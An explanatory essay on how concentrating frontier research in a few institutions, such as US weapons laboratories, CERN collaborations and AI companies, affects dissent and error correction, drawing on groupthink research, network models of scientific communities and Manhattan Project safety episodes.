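# How concentrating frontier research in a few institutions affects internal dissent and error correction

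## What counts as dissent and error correction, and how can past cases be read?

Frontier research is leading-edge work that requires equipment, data, money or clearances few institutions have. A field's concentration is the degree to which a few institutions do its frontier research. In some fields, a handful do nearly all of it. Two laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, design the nuclear explosives in the United States arsenal. CERN, near Geneva, runs the world's highest-energy particle collider, and a few companies train the most capable AI systems.

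Concentrating research affects safety because the people who can see a danger are usually the ones doing the work. If a reactor calculation is wrong, the people able to notice often work for the institution that made the mistake, while outsiders lack the data or the permission to check. Whether anyone fixes the mistake then depends a good deal on how the institution treats members who object. People in large, well-connected institutions may agree with each other too easily and punish those who don't. But these institutions also have the expertise and spare teams to find errors that a small group would miss. Researchers also study this dispute using mathematical models of research networks.

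### Who governs a laboratory or a collaboration

A national laboratory is a government-owned research site, in the United States usually run by a university or company under contract. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, oversaw the system from 1946 to 1975, and the Department of Energy (DOE) has owned most of the laboratories since 1977. Congress provides most of the money through the department. The contractor hires, promotes and dismisses the scientists, but the government grants and withdraws the security clearance, the official permission to see secret information, which a weapons scientist needs to work. The government can therefore end a weapons scientist's career in a way that doesn't look like a firing.

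The three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration, an agency inside the DOE. A committee of the US National Academies examined this relationship using figures from about 2010. Headquarters in Washington set priorities and programme funding, and site offices near each laboratory oversaw budgets, regulation and the contract. At Los Alamos and Livermore, roughly 30 percent of the contractor's fee was fixed and the rest depended on a yearly evaluation, with only 6 to 10 percent of that variable part tied directly to the quality of science and engineering. Los Alamos had just over $54 million at stake in fiscal year 2010, so perhaps $3 million to $5 million depended directly on the science, and a larger share depended on operational goals such as security, safety and administration. This arguably both helps and hurts a safety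 critic, because the contractor earns money by operating safely but may lose money when someone reports a safety problem.

The committee also found no apparent mechanism for settling technical disagreements between the agency and its laboratories. On one occasion headquarters tried to overrule a laboratory's scientific judgement on how to carry out a task, and a congressional report later included language opposing the order. Both organisations in that dispute had budgets and allies in Congress, whereas a single physicist has far fewer resources for contesting a decision.

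A physics collaboration is a team of hundreds or thousands of people from many institutes that runs one experiment and publishes jointly. Members' own universities and institutes pay their salaries, national funding agencies pay for most of the detector, and a host laboratory supplies the accelerator. In the large CERN experiments, a board with a representative from each institute elects a spokesperson, who leads the experiment but does not employ its members. The collaboration cannot dismiss a physicist, but it controls access to the data and a place on the author list, and its board can exclude an institute. A tenured professor can survive exclusion, but for a doctoral student whose thesis needs the data, it may be about as bad as dismissal.

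### Dissent, whistleblowing and ordinary error

Error correction is the finding, admission and repair of a mistaken result or safety judgement. Most of it is routine, as when an engineer finds a wrong sign in a computer code and tells the group, which reruns the numbers. Dissent is open disagreement by a member with the institution's technical or safety judgement, so it can start only after the institution has made one. Whistleblowing is reporting a danger or wrongdoing to someone with power to act, inside or outside the institution. One person can do all three by finding a fault, losing the argument about it and then writing to an inspector. The distinctions still matter, partly because whistleblower law covers certain disclosures but not disagreement as such.

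Retaliation is punishing a person for dissent or whistleblowing, by dismissing or demoting them or by cutting off their funds or access. It is hard to prove, because institutions also demote people for bad work. Brian Martin, a social scientist who has collected cases of suppressed dissent in science, proposes a double-standard test, which checks whether colleagues whose performance was similar or worse were treated the same way as the critic. A second test is whether opponents answer the scientist's argument in a journal, which is normal, or put pressure on the scientist by writing to their employer or funder to attack their right to speak.

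One of Martin's cases shows the limits of such tests. In 1981 Melvin Reuber headed a pathology laboratory at the Frederick Cancer Research Center, part of the US National Cancer Institute, and had published over 100 papers. Reuber's studies linking pesticides to cancer had helped bring about bans on several products. The centre's director, who had earlier given Reuber the highest commendations, then sent a letter severely reprimanding Reuber and questioning the quality of this work. The substance of the letter soon appeared in a petrochemical industry newsletter, and companies used it to discredit Reuber. The abrupt reversal and the leak both point to suppression. But Martin insists that being suppressed does not make a critic right, and this evidence does not show whether Reuber had read the tissue slides correctly.

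### Exit and voice

The usual terms for a discontented member's choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit is leaving, voice is calling for improvement, and loyalty is the attachment that leads some people to stay and complain when they could leave. Hirschman thought exit and voice worked like a hydraulic system, in which departures release the pressure that would otherwise drive complaint. Something like this seems to have happened at Los Alamos, where a senior staff member told the National Academies committee that three world-class scientists in one group had left because they could not work under the paperwork and controls. Their departure presumably also left the laboratory with fewer people in a good position to complain.

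The political theorist Brian Barry objected that leaving and speaking out are separate decisions. A person can resign and speak out, or stay and keep quiet. Scientists with security clearances mostly can't resign and speak out, because their duty of secrecy outlasts the job.

Concentration makes it harder to leave. A warhead designer who falls out with Los Alamos can apply to Livermore, but no other American employer designs warheads. How this affects voice is disputed. In 2017 William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder published a formal model in which a government tries to take something from a citizen, who can leave, protest or put up with it. If the thing is worth *v*, the citizen would lose *c* by leaving, and the government would lose *L* if the citizen left, then the government backs down only if *L* is greater than *v* and *c* is less than *v*. Their example is Sweden's Wallenberg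 family, which controlled 40 percent of the country's stock market and could take its capital abroad, so governments kept taxes on invested capital low without the family having to ask.

If we apply the model, which concerns states, to a laboratory, concentration raises *c* because there are few other employers. It may also raise *L*, because the laboratory cannot easily replace the few people who understand a particular weapon or detector. So scarce expertise gives bargaining power mainly to people who also have somewhere attractive to go. For example, a famous designer with a university chair waiting can make demands that a junior analyst cannot.

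*Taking Voice Seriously* (2022) disputes the conclusion that voice without exit is powerless. When nobody can leave, a shared grievance gives everybody a reason to speak up, and people who have stayed for years know one another well enough to organise. On that account, critics are weakest when only some people can leave, because the ablest can go and the rest are too few or too scattered to act. The argument is reasonable, but its examples come from water prices, fuel prices and neighbourhoods. Secret laboratories practise compartmentalisation, the rule that staff learn only what their own task requires, and people who may not discuss their work with each other will struggle to discover that they share a worry.

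### Groupthink and the evidence for it

Exit and voice are options for a member who already has an objection. *Groupthink*, by the psychologist Irving Janis, deals with an earlier stage, when the objection fails to form. Janis introduced the term in 1971 to describe members of a cohesive group wanting agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. The best-known example is the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, set out strong objections in a memorandum and then said little in the meetings. The President's brother told Schlesinger the decision was made and not to push further. The Secretary of State did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the group.

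From cases of this kind Janis drew eight symptoms:

- an illusion of invulnerability
- rationalising away of warnings
- unquestioned belief in the group's own morality
- stereotyped views of opponents
- direct pressure on doubters
- self-censorship
- an illusion of unanimity
- self-appointed "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the leader

Janis distinguished groupthink from fear. In groupthink, a member absorbs the group's norms and stops doubting without noticing, whereas a frightened member still has doubts but decides to keep quiet. The distinction matters in practice because protection against dismissal helps a frightened employee but not one who has stopped doubting. It fits Janis's own example badly, though, because Schlesinger plainly had doubts.

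Later tests supported only parts of the theory. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the case studies and eleven laboratory studies. Cohesion, which Janis had put at the centre, predicted groupthink weakly or not at all, and in one experiment the members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more. Leadership was a better predictor. Groups whose leaders pushed a preferred answer tended to mention fewer facts and consider fewer solutions. Philip Tetlock and colleagues analysed ten historical decisions and similarly found that faulty structure and procedure strongly predicted consensus-seeking, while cohesion predicted it only weakly. Esser thought it was too early to judge the theory as a whole.

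Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink in 25 years. Few of the experiments had produced the bad decisions that supposedly define groupthink, and none had supported the full causal chain from conditions to symptoms to defective decisions. Even the leadership result is weaker on their reading, because the experiments showed that a directive leader limits discussion but not that the decision suffered.

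Fuller and Aldag (1998), in *Organizational Tonypandy*, complained that journals and textbooks were presenting groupthink as fact despite remarkably little support. They had a stake in the debate, having proposed a rival model of group problem-solving in *Beyond Fiasco* (1993). Won-Woo Park produced stronger evidence against the theory in an experiment from 2000, cited in Aldag's *Groupthink* (2022), which tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Two came out as predicted, and seven were statistically significant in the opposite direction. Park concluded that Janis was "only partially correct", but the results support the theory less than that phrase suggests.

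Conditions in these experiments were very different from those in a weapons laboratory. Some asked small groups to rank the survival value of items left after a fire at sea, and no participant's livelihood depended on the answer. The experiments do not show that institutions never talk themselves into error, but they do make "groupthink" a poor default explanation when an institution has erred. They give reason to look for more specific causes, such as a director who announced the answer first or a review with no procedure for hearing objections.

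### Longino's conditions for effective criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino came at the matter from the side of the institution. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), Longino argued that a community's agreement deserves to count as knowledge only if it has survived effective criticism, and set four conditions for that:

1. There are recognised venues for criticism, such as journals, seminars and review panels.
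2. There is uptake: over time the community changes its beliefs in response to criticism, and does not merely put up with it.
3. Critics and defenders share public standards, so that an objection can be relevant to something both sides accept.
4. Members have equality of intellectual authority, which Longino later called "tempered" because it allows for differences in expertise. Nobody's view prevails through rank or political power alone.

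An institution can meet one of Longino's conditions and fail another. A laboratory with an open-door policy has a venue for criticism, but there is no uptake if no design ever changes after a visit. Secrecy limits venues to people with the right clearance, and depending on a superior for that clearance undermines equality. The conditions are a philosophical standard rather than a tested theory of which institutions make fewer mistakes, but we can use them to describe a failure more exactly than by calling it "suppression".

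### Which cases survive

Known past cases are a biased sample, because outsiders learn of a dispute inside a closed institution mostly when somebody leaks, somebody sues, or events prove the critic right. Suppose the staff of one laboratory raise 100 serious objections. Managers fix 90 of the problems, eight critics give up quietly after a warning, and two are fired and go to court. A historian working from court records finds only the two dismissals and may conclude that the laboratory always punishes critics, when in fact ten of the 100 objections led to bad treatment. If the staff of a second laboratory are too afraid to object at all, the historian finds no disputes there, and that laboratory looks better than the first even though it is worse.

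The numbers are invented, but both kinds of undercounting are real. Martin notes that most cases of suppression are little known, that the people responsible almost never call it suppression, and that a blocked paper or a refused grant is nearly impossible to tell from an ordinary rejection. Surveys can reveal some of what known cases miss. In a 1990s survey of 70 senior Australian environmental scientists, more than half said that speaking out on environmental issues could jeopardise careers or funding, and fewer than one in five said it could not. The survey measured what scientists believed rather than how often punishment followed, but that belief is enough to keep people quiet. Cases where dissent quietly succeeded are, if anything, harder to find, because they don't lead to lawsuits that would leave a record.

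People also remember critics whose warnings came true and forget those who were wrong, so famous cases make critics look more reliable than they are. Historical cases can show that something happened and how it happened, but not how often institutions silence people. The best cases rest on documents written before anyone knew the outcome, and they are more informative when compared with disputes that ended well.

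With those limits in mind, a case is worth most when it can answer five questions:

1. **What did the critic claim?** "The calculation omits a term" and "the managers are reckless" need different evidence.
2. **Who could hear it?** The audience may have been a supervisor, a cleared review panel, a rival laboratory, Congress or the public, and not all of them had power to act.
3. **What happened to the critic?** The answer should include the slower penalties, such as lost funding or access, and a comparison with colleagues who kept quiet.
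4. **Was the critic right?** This needs technical evidence separate from the story of how the institution behaved. Sometimes the answer is "partly", or nobody knows.
5. **What corrected the error, if there was one?** It may have been the critic's argument, an accident, or an independent check, meaning a test by people who share neither the data, the assumptions nor the interests of those they are checking.

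## Do tightly connected research communities correct errors better or worse?

Because known cases are a biased sample, some philosophers and economists have simulated research communities on a computer and counted how often the communities settle on the wrong answer. These counts include the kinds of failures that nobody leaks or sues over. But most simulations leave out bosses, secrecy and punishment, so their results need to be checked against experiments with people and data on real fields.

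### Zollman's model

In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, adapted a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Researchers choose between an old method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new method is better. Then they repeat three steps:

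1. Researchers whose belief is above 0.5 use the new method, and the rest use the old one.
2. Those using the new method get results, which partly depend on luck.
3. Everyone looks at their own results and those of their neighbours in the network, and updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

Using the old method produces no evidence about the new one, so if everyone abandons the new method by mistake, the community never finds out.

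Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers, A to D, and a new treatment that really is better. A disappointing result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each disappointing result multiplies a researcher's odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. D starts with a belief of 0.66 that it is better, or odds of about 1.94 to 1.

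At the start, only C and D think well enough of the treatment to test it, and both get disappointing results. If all four researchers share everything, the odds each gives that the treatment is better fall to four-ninths of their previous value. Even D's confidence drops below 0.5, so no one tests the treatment again, although it is the better one. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or about one in six.

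Now suppose the same four people stand in a ring, in the order A, C, B, D, and each hears only from their two neighbours. D's neighbours, A and B, did not test the treatment, so D knows of only one bad result and carries on.

| Researcher | Belief at the start | After sharing with everyone | After sharing around the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
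| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

One more bad result would still make D give up. If D works alone, the chance that later bad results never outnumber the good ones is only one in three, but that is better than no chance. If D's good results come to outnumber the bad by three, B will start using the treatment, and C will then see B's results.

Zollman ran larger versions 10,000 times each on three networks: a ring, a wheel (a ring plus one person linked to everybody) and a complete network, where everybody sees everyone's results. Groups in the ring found the better method most often and groups in the complete network least often, though the complete network was much faster. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six people. Among the six-person networks, the proportion of possible links that were present predicted failure better than any other common measure. Having one unusually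 well-connected member made no difference in itself. When only one person in a six-person group was still testing the new method, that person was almost three times as likely to stop in the next round in the complete network as in the most reliable network.

Something like this happened in research on stomach ulcers. In the early twentieth century, doctors seriously considered both bacteria and excess acid as causes. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and attributed earlier sightings to contamination. Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Most researchers dropped the bacterial theory for over twenty years, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it with work that won the 2005 Nobel Prize in medicine. Most of those who abandoned the theory were responding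 sensibly to a large and careful study. The Greek doctor John Lykoudis didn't abandon it, and treated patients with antibiotics from 1958, reportedly with great success. He could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him.

In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman made the researchers stubborn. Very stubborn researchers did best when they shared everything, because no single run of bad luck could persuade them all to quit. Those who shared little often failed to agree. A community in this model needs what Zollman calls transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough to keep testing going and then ends.

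### When the effect disappears

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reruns Zollman's model with a much wider range of settings and finds that the advantage of sparse networks, which it names the Zollman effect, occurs in only a small part of that range. Zollman had set the old method to succeed 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51 percent of the time and disappeared at 52.5 percent.

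Community size also matters. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better method in 99.12 percent of runs and the ring in 100 percent. But the ring took about a hundred times as long, averaging 1,977 rounds compared with 20 for the complete network. Rosenstock and colleagues never found the complete network more accurate than the ring in this model, though the difference was sometimes too small to detect.

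So the effect is strongest when the community is small, each round brings little data and the two methods are nearly equal. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), which ran the model on a record of real, changing social contacts, fits this pattern. Wrong consensus appeared only in the complete network used for comparison, and only on the harder problems.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that we should worry somewhat less about the effect, since nobody knows which real communities resemble the vulnerable ones. That seems right for science in general, but communities that judge safety in a concentrated field arguably do resemble them, because they contain few independent groups and serious accidents are so rare that the data barely distinguish a good design from a bad one. Suppose one reactor design has a severe accident once in 1,000 years of operation and another once in 10,000. Over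 ten years, either design has at least a 99 percent chance of having no severe accident.

Even then, cutting communication would be a strange remedy, because it leaves people with less data when data are already scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues would rather have researchers keep exploring an option that looks worse, or have the community set a standard for how much evidence it needs before dropping a theory. A laboratory could do the first by paying somebody to keep testing a safety assumption after most colleagues consider it settled.

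The original model assumes that everyone reports honestly, so it leaves out how sharing can also help scientists resist biased data. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) cites a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which an industry feeds scientists biased data. The highly connected communities did best in that model, presumably because their members had more honest results to set against the biased ones. If managers with a stake in the answer control which results staff see, isolating the staff from outside colleagues is likely to make matters worse.

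### Adding pressure to conform

Zollman's researchers always act on their beliefs. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, dropped this assumption by giving researchers a reward for doing what their neighbours do. If *a* neighbours used the old method in the last round and *b* used the new one, a researcher values the two methods as follows:

- old method: *k*(*a* − *b*) + its expected success rate
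- new method: *k*(*b* − *a*) + its expected success rate

The number *k* measures how strongly a researcher wants to conform. If *k* = 0.1, each neighbour who uses a method adds 0.1 to its value for the researcher, and each neighbour who uses the other method subtracts 0.1. Consider a researcher who correctly believes that the new method works 55 percent of the time and the old one 50 percent. In a complete network of ten where the other nine use the old method, the old method is worth 0.9 + 0.50 = 1.40 to this researcher and the new one is worth −0.9 + 0.55 = −0.35, so the researcher conforms. In a ring, if one neighbour uses each method, the pressures cancel out and the researcher chooses based on the evidence.

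Weatherall and O'Connor simulated groups of ten in random networks. When conformity hardly mattered (*k* = 0.0005), the whole group ended up using the better of two methods 96 percent of the time. At *k* = 0.1, the figure was 55 percent, little better than a coin toss. Simulations with more than two methods show how little the evidence counts under strong conformity. At *k* = 0.5, groups picked the best of three methods 34 percent of the time, the best of four 25 percent and the best of five 19 percent, about what random choice would give. With no conformity, they found the best of five more than 88 percent of the time.

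The network's shape now made a large difference, up from a modest one before. At *k* = 0.1, groups in a ring settled on the better method 87 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for groups in a wheel. The person at the hub of the wheel influences everyone but is also under pressure from everyone, so tends to pass on the majority's choice whether or not it is right.

In many of these failures, some members privately and correctly believe the new method is better but use the old one anyway, so they never produce the results that might persuade the others. They resemble frightened employees more than victims of groupthink, since they keep their doubts but don't act on them. A fairly easy remedy may be to let researchers occasionally ignore the group and act on their own beliefs. When Weatherall and O'Connor tested this, a small amount of such independence had almost no effect, but larger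 amounts made groups increasingly likely to reach the truth.

Weatherall and O'Connor also found that conformity did less damage when one method was much better than the other, partly because researchers then had more to lose by going along. They discuss Ignaz Semmelweis, the Viennese physician whose colleagues rejected hand-washing in the 1840s although it sharply cut deaths in the maternity ward. The doctors who refused to wash were risking their patients' lives rather than their own. People who decide on safety but work far from the hazard are in a similar position. Raising the stakes may not help with difficult questions, though. In a 1996 experiment that Weatherall and O'Connor cite, people conformed less when told the task was important and paid for correct answers, but on hard tasks the same incentives made them conform more.

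Nobody has measured *k* in a laboratory or a company, so the 55 percent figure does not estimate how often real institutions get things right. The general finding that conformity does harm is more robust, because Weatherall and O'Connor saw it across nearly all the settings they tried. The main exception was the complete network with some random experimentation, where strong conformity could help minority views persist longer and so improve results.

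### Experiments with real people

Research problems often have thousands of possible solutions, rather than two methods to choose between, and a group can get stuck on a solution that is only decent, as many of them are. In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* (2007), Lazer and Friedman simulated groups whose less successful members copied the more successful ones. On complex problems, networks that spread information quickly did better than slower ones at first but worse in the long run, because everyone soon copied the same middling solution and stopped looking for others.

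In 2012, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched for the best spot on a landscape with many peaks, sharing what they found over one of eight networks. Groups whose networks spread information efficiently did better than groups with less efficient networks, even though the problem was designed to favour the less efficient ones.

A later experiment again had the opposite result. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, recruited 180 people with training in statistics and ran eight pairs of competitions to build predictive models. In each pair, members of one group could see the best solutions from their whole group, while members of the other could see only those of four neighbours. After the first round, the fully connected groups' solutions were on average 69 percent better. By the end of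 round 15, the sparsely connected groups had won all eight contests, and their best solutions were on average 20 percent better. The sparse groups found the best possible solution in four of the eight contests, while the fully connected groups never found it.

Both groups in each pair began with the same set of solutions and explored equally often. Middling solutions spread more slowly through the sparse groups, so their members kept working from more varied solutions and their exploration was more productive. But the design made this result more likely. It rewarded steady improvement, returned participants to their old solution whenever a new one scored worse, and let them share solutions but not discuss them.

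Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how people use their connections. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, reproduced both results in simulations by changing how members learn from one another. Well-connected networks did better when members adopted the most common solution around them, and sparse networks did better when members copied the best performer. Copying the best performer spreads one person's solution very fast, while waiting for a solution to become common slows its spread. These agents followed the majority in order to find good solutions, whereas Weatherall and O'Connor's agents valued fitting in for its own sake, so the result does not support conformity of that kind.

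A more recent model, in Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson's *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), distinguishes copying from collaborating, which matters more for error correction. Each of 16 simulated agents had one of 100 skills, which determined which distant solutions it could see. Agents that copied moved to the position of a neighbour with a better solution. Agents that collaborated stayed where they were and asked their neighbours what improvements they could see from there. A sparse line of agents outperformed a fully connected group when agents only copied, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, but the fully connected group did better when they only collaborated, as in Mason and Watts's experiment. On complex problems, the best solution found by a fully connected group that only copied was worse than the best found by the same agents working alone.

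A safety review can be a form of copying or of collaboration. Reviewers who read a colleague's conclusion and sign it are copying, and mistakes spread faster when more of them are connected. More connections help when reviewers collaborate, as when people with different training look at the same design and describe what they each see.

All of these experiments and simulations concern finding better solutions, which is only part of error correction. Every participant in Brackbill and Centola's competitions could see a solution's score, so nobody had to persuade others that it was better. In most safety disputes, the two sides disagree about which solution is better.

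### Evidence from real fields

Field data on how concentration affects accuracy are scarce. The most direct study is *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019). The researchers collected 51,292 published claims that a particular drug or chemical changes the activity of a particular gene, and checked them against LINCS L1000, a programme that tests large numbers of such effects in a uniform way. In the 3,363 articles the claims came from, 60,159 findings supported the claims and only 4,253, about 7 percent of the total, contradicted them.

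Danchev and colleagues found that claims from a single paper matched the uniform tests about 19 percent more often than chance would predict, and claims from several papers about 45 percent more often. They then compared the communities behind the 2,493 claims with at least two published findings. Claims replicated less well when the same authors appeared on many of the papers and used similar methods, and better when separate teams had used different methods.

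This is expected if ten papers by overlapping authors amount to fewer than ten independent tests. But the study is observational, and a claim may fail in LINCS because the original experiment used different cells or doses. "Centralised" here also means overlapping authorship around a claim, so a large institution with several separate teams might not count as centralised. Agreement between papers can also mislead, since repeated confirmation is not enough to bring a community to the truth in the mathematical model of *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (2019).

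In a second study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin compared the subfields of 452 star life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose stars lived. After a star died, the star's collaborators published less in the subfield. People who had never worked with the star published about 8 percent more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

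Premature deaths have little to do with the state of a field, so it is reasonable to think that the deaths caused the change. Few of the stars had held the editorial or grant-committee posts that would have let them block rivals, so the outsiders had apparently stayed away by choice. A historian looking for suppressed critics in those fields would have found almost none. The study shows only that the fields took new directions without the stars, not that the stars were wrong.

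Research on team size is more contested. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects and found that small teams scored higher on average on a disruption index. The index is (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*), where *i* is the number of later works that cite the work but none of its references, *j* the number that cite both, and *k* the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means that later authors treat the work as a fresh start, and a score near −1 means they treat it as an addition to earlier work.

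The index automatically gives a paper a score of 1 if its references are missing from the database and anybody cites it, and scores tend to fall over time merely because reference lists have grown longer. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli tried to correct for such effects and found that the link between small teams and disruption was very weak, and that it reversed for teams of eight or more. Even a perfect version would measure novelty rather than accuracy. A huge collaboration that confirms a predicted particle scores low on disruption, but it may be very good at catching its own mistakes. So team size alone is poor evidence that large institutions correct errors badly.

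### Applying the models to a few large institutions

The part of Zollman's model that applies best to real institutions is the trap, in which an error survives because everyone who might have found it has stopped testing. Concentration probably makes this more likely. In the model, each researcher decides separately whether to continue testing, so one stubborn person can keep the better method under study. In a national laboratory or a company, one programme office can end the work of everyone testing an idea, including those who still believe in it.

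Sparse networks do well only if results can eventually reach everyone, so the model doesn't justify secrecy. In *Temporal Network Epistemology*, the random networks performed worse because they often broke into separate pieces, and some small pieces contained nobody who wanted to try the better option. Compartmentalisation can split a weapons programme in the same way. A team that takes a safety assumption for granted may never learn that a team down the corridor has evidence against it.

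These models also mostly leave out hierarchy. Their links run both ways, so anyone who influences others can also be influenced by them. Weatherall and O'Connor acknowledge that they leave out people who are influential but under little pressure themselves, a description that fits many laboratory directors. Such a director could free a group from a bad consensus or impose one. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* found that centralisation helped groups solve problems when information flowed both ways, but not when a central core sent information to the periphery without receiving any back.

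The models represent punishment least well. The conformity reward represents mild social pressure at best, because a researcher who defies the group loses little and can defy it again in the next round. Dismissal or the loss of a clearance removes the researcher from the network. In the ring of four, D was the only researcher still testing the better treatment, so firing D would have ended those tests, just as sharing the bad results with everyone would have.

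## How were objections handled in the Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project, the United States Army's wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, relied heavily on compartmentalisation. General Leslie Groves, the engineer in charge, spread the work over several closed sites. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, concentrating the rare isotope uranium-235 for use in a bomb. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago worked on reactors and plutonium. Los Alamos in New Mexico, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed the bomb. Many workers at Oak Ridge did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb.

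Scientists who warned of an accident usually got a hearing, since an accident would have hurt the project too. Objections to dropping the bomb on a city had much less effect, and some of the scientists who raised them may have suffered for it later.

### The uranium at Oak Ridge

The only detailed account of the danger at Oak Ridge comes from *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk given about thirty years later by the physicist Richard Feynman, who had been a young group leader at Los Alamos. According to Feynman, Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong, and the physicist Emilio Segrè asked to go and watch. The Army at first refused because its policy was to keep Los Alamos information at Los Alamos. When Segrè went, he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the enriched material the same way.

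A chain reaction starts when enough uranium-235 is close together for the neutrons from each splitting nucleus to split at least one more. The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much. It did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. Feynman recalled that the dangerous amount in water was a hundredth of the amount in a bomb. Modern figures put the ratio closer to a thirtieth, with about 0.8 kilograms of uranium-235 needed in water and about 23 kilograms as solid metal surrounded by water. An accident would have produced a burst of radiation that could kill people nearby, not a bomb-like explosion.

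Oppenheimer told Segrè to survey the whole Oak Ridge plant while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be stored together. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall.

A colonel wanted Feynman to give staff at the Oak Ridge uranium plant safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied, as Oppenheimer had told him to, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood how it worked. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Preventing an accidental chain reaction was fairly easy once the staff knew to keep the boxes of uranium apart and add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions. Oak Ridge staff then formed groups to do their own calculations,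 and engineers redesigned the plant. By late 1945, according to Y-12's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*, the physicist Dixon Callihan was setting up a group there to research the same hazard.

The National Park Service also mentions Feynman's brief work on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge, but the account of the conversations relies on his memory, and he enjoyed telling stories about himself. If the story is broadly right, secrecy had kept the Oak Ridge staff from knowing enough to raise a warning, so there was none to suppress. Segrè found the danger by luck while looking into a different problem. Oak Ridge then corrected it quickly because the fix was cheap and Feynman had the backing of a laboratory the Army could not do without.

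### Open discussion inside Los Alamos

Groves wanted extreme compartmentalisation inside Los Alamos as well. Oppenheimer and others insisted that science could not work that way and, according to an essay in Truthout, won considerable openness within the laboratory. This mainly took the form of a weekly colloquium, where scientists from different divisions heard about one another's problems. People outside Los Alamos had no comparable forum. The Nuclear Museum reports that Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came with the British delegation, attended the colloquium.

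Even inside the project, some people didn't know what they were working on. The Army had sent young technicians to run calculations on punched-card machines without telling them what the numbers meant. Oppenheimer got permission from the security office for Feynman to explain the project to them. Feynman recalled that the group had solved three problems in the nine months before this and solved nine in the next three months. The technicians also invented a way to fix a mistake by rerunning only the cards near it while the main calculation continued. Some of the improvement probably came from Feynman, who had just replaced a manager distracted by playing with the machines. Still, people who don't know what a calculation is for will find it hard to notice when the answer looks wrong.

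Even when discussion was open, not everyone was willing to disagree. Feynman remembered that Niels Bohr, the most revered physicist to visit Los Alamos, asked to talk with him privately before meeting the senior staff. Bohr's son explained that Feynman was the only one who would tell Bohr when an idea was crazy.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction could spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, quickly dismissed the idea, but Arthur Compton, who directed the project's work in Chicago, took it seriously.

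Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the fullest early calculation of whether a bomb could start self-sustaining fusion in the air in August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy that fusion adds to the hot air each second, *G*, with the energy the air loses as radiation, *L*. The reaction can sustain itself only if *G* is greater than *L*. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen fused more easily than anyone expected, but *L*/*G*, which they called the safety factor, still never fell below about 1.6, and it came that low only at temperatures above 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to such a temperature would have taken a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres, and they had left out another way the air would lose energy.

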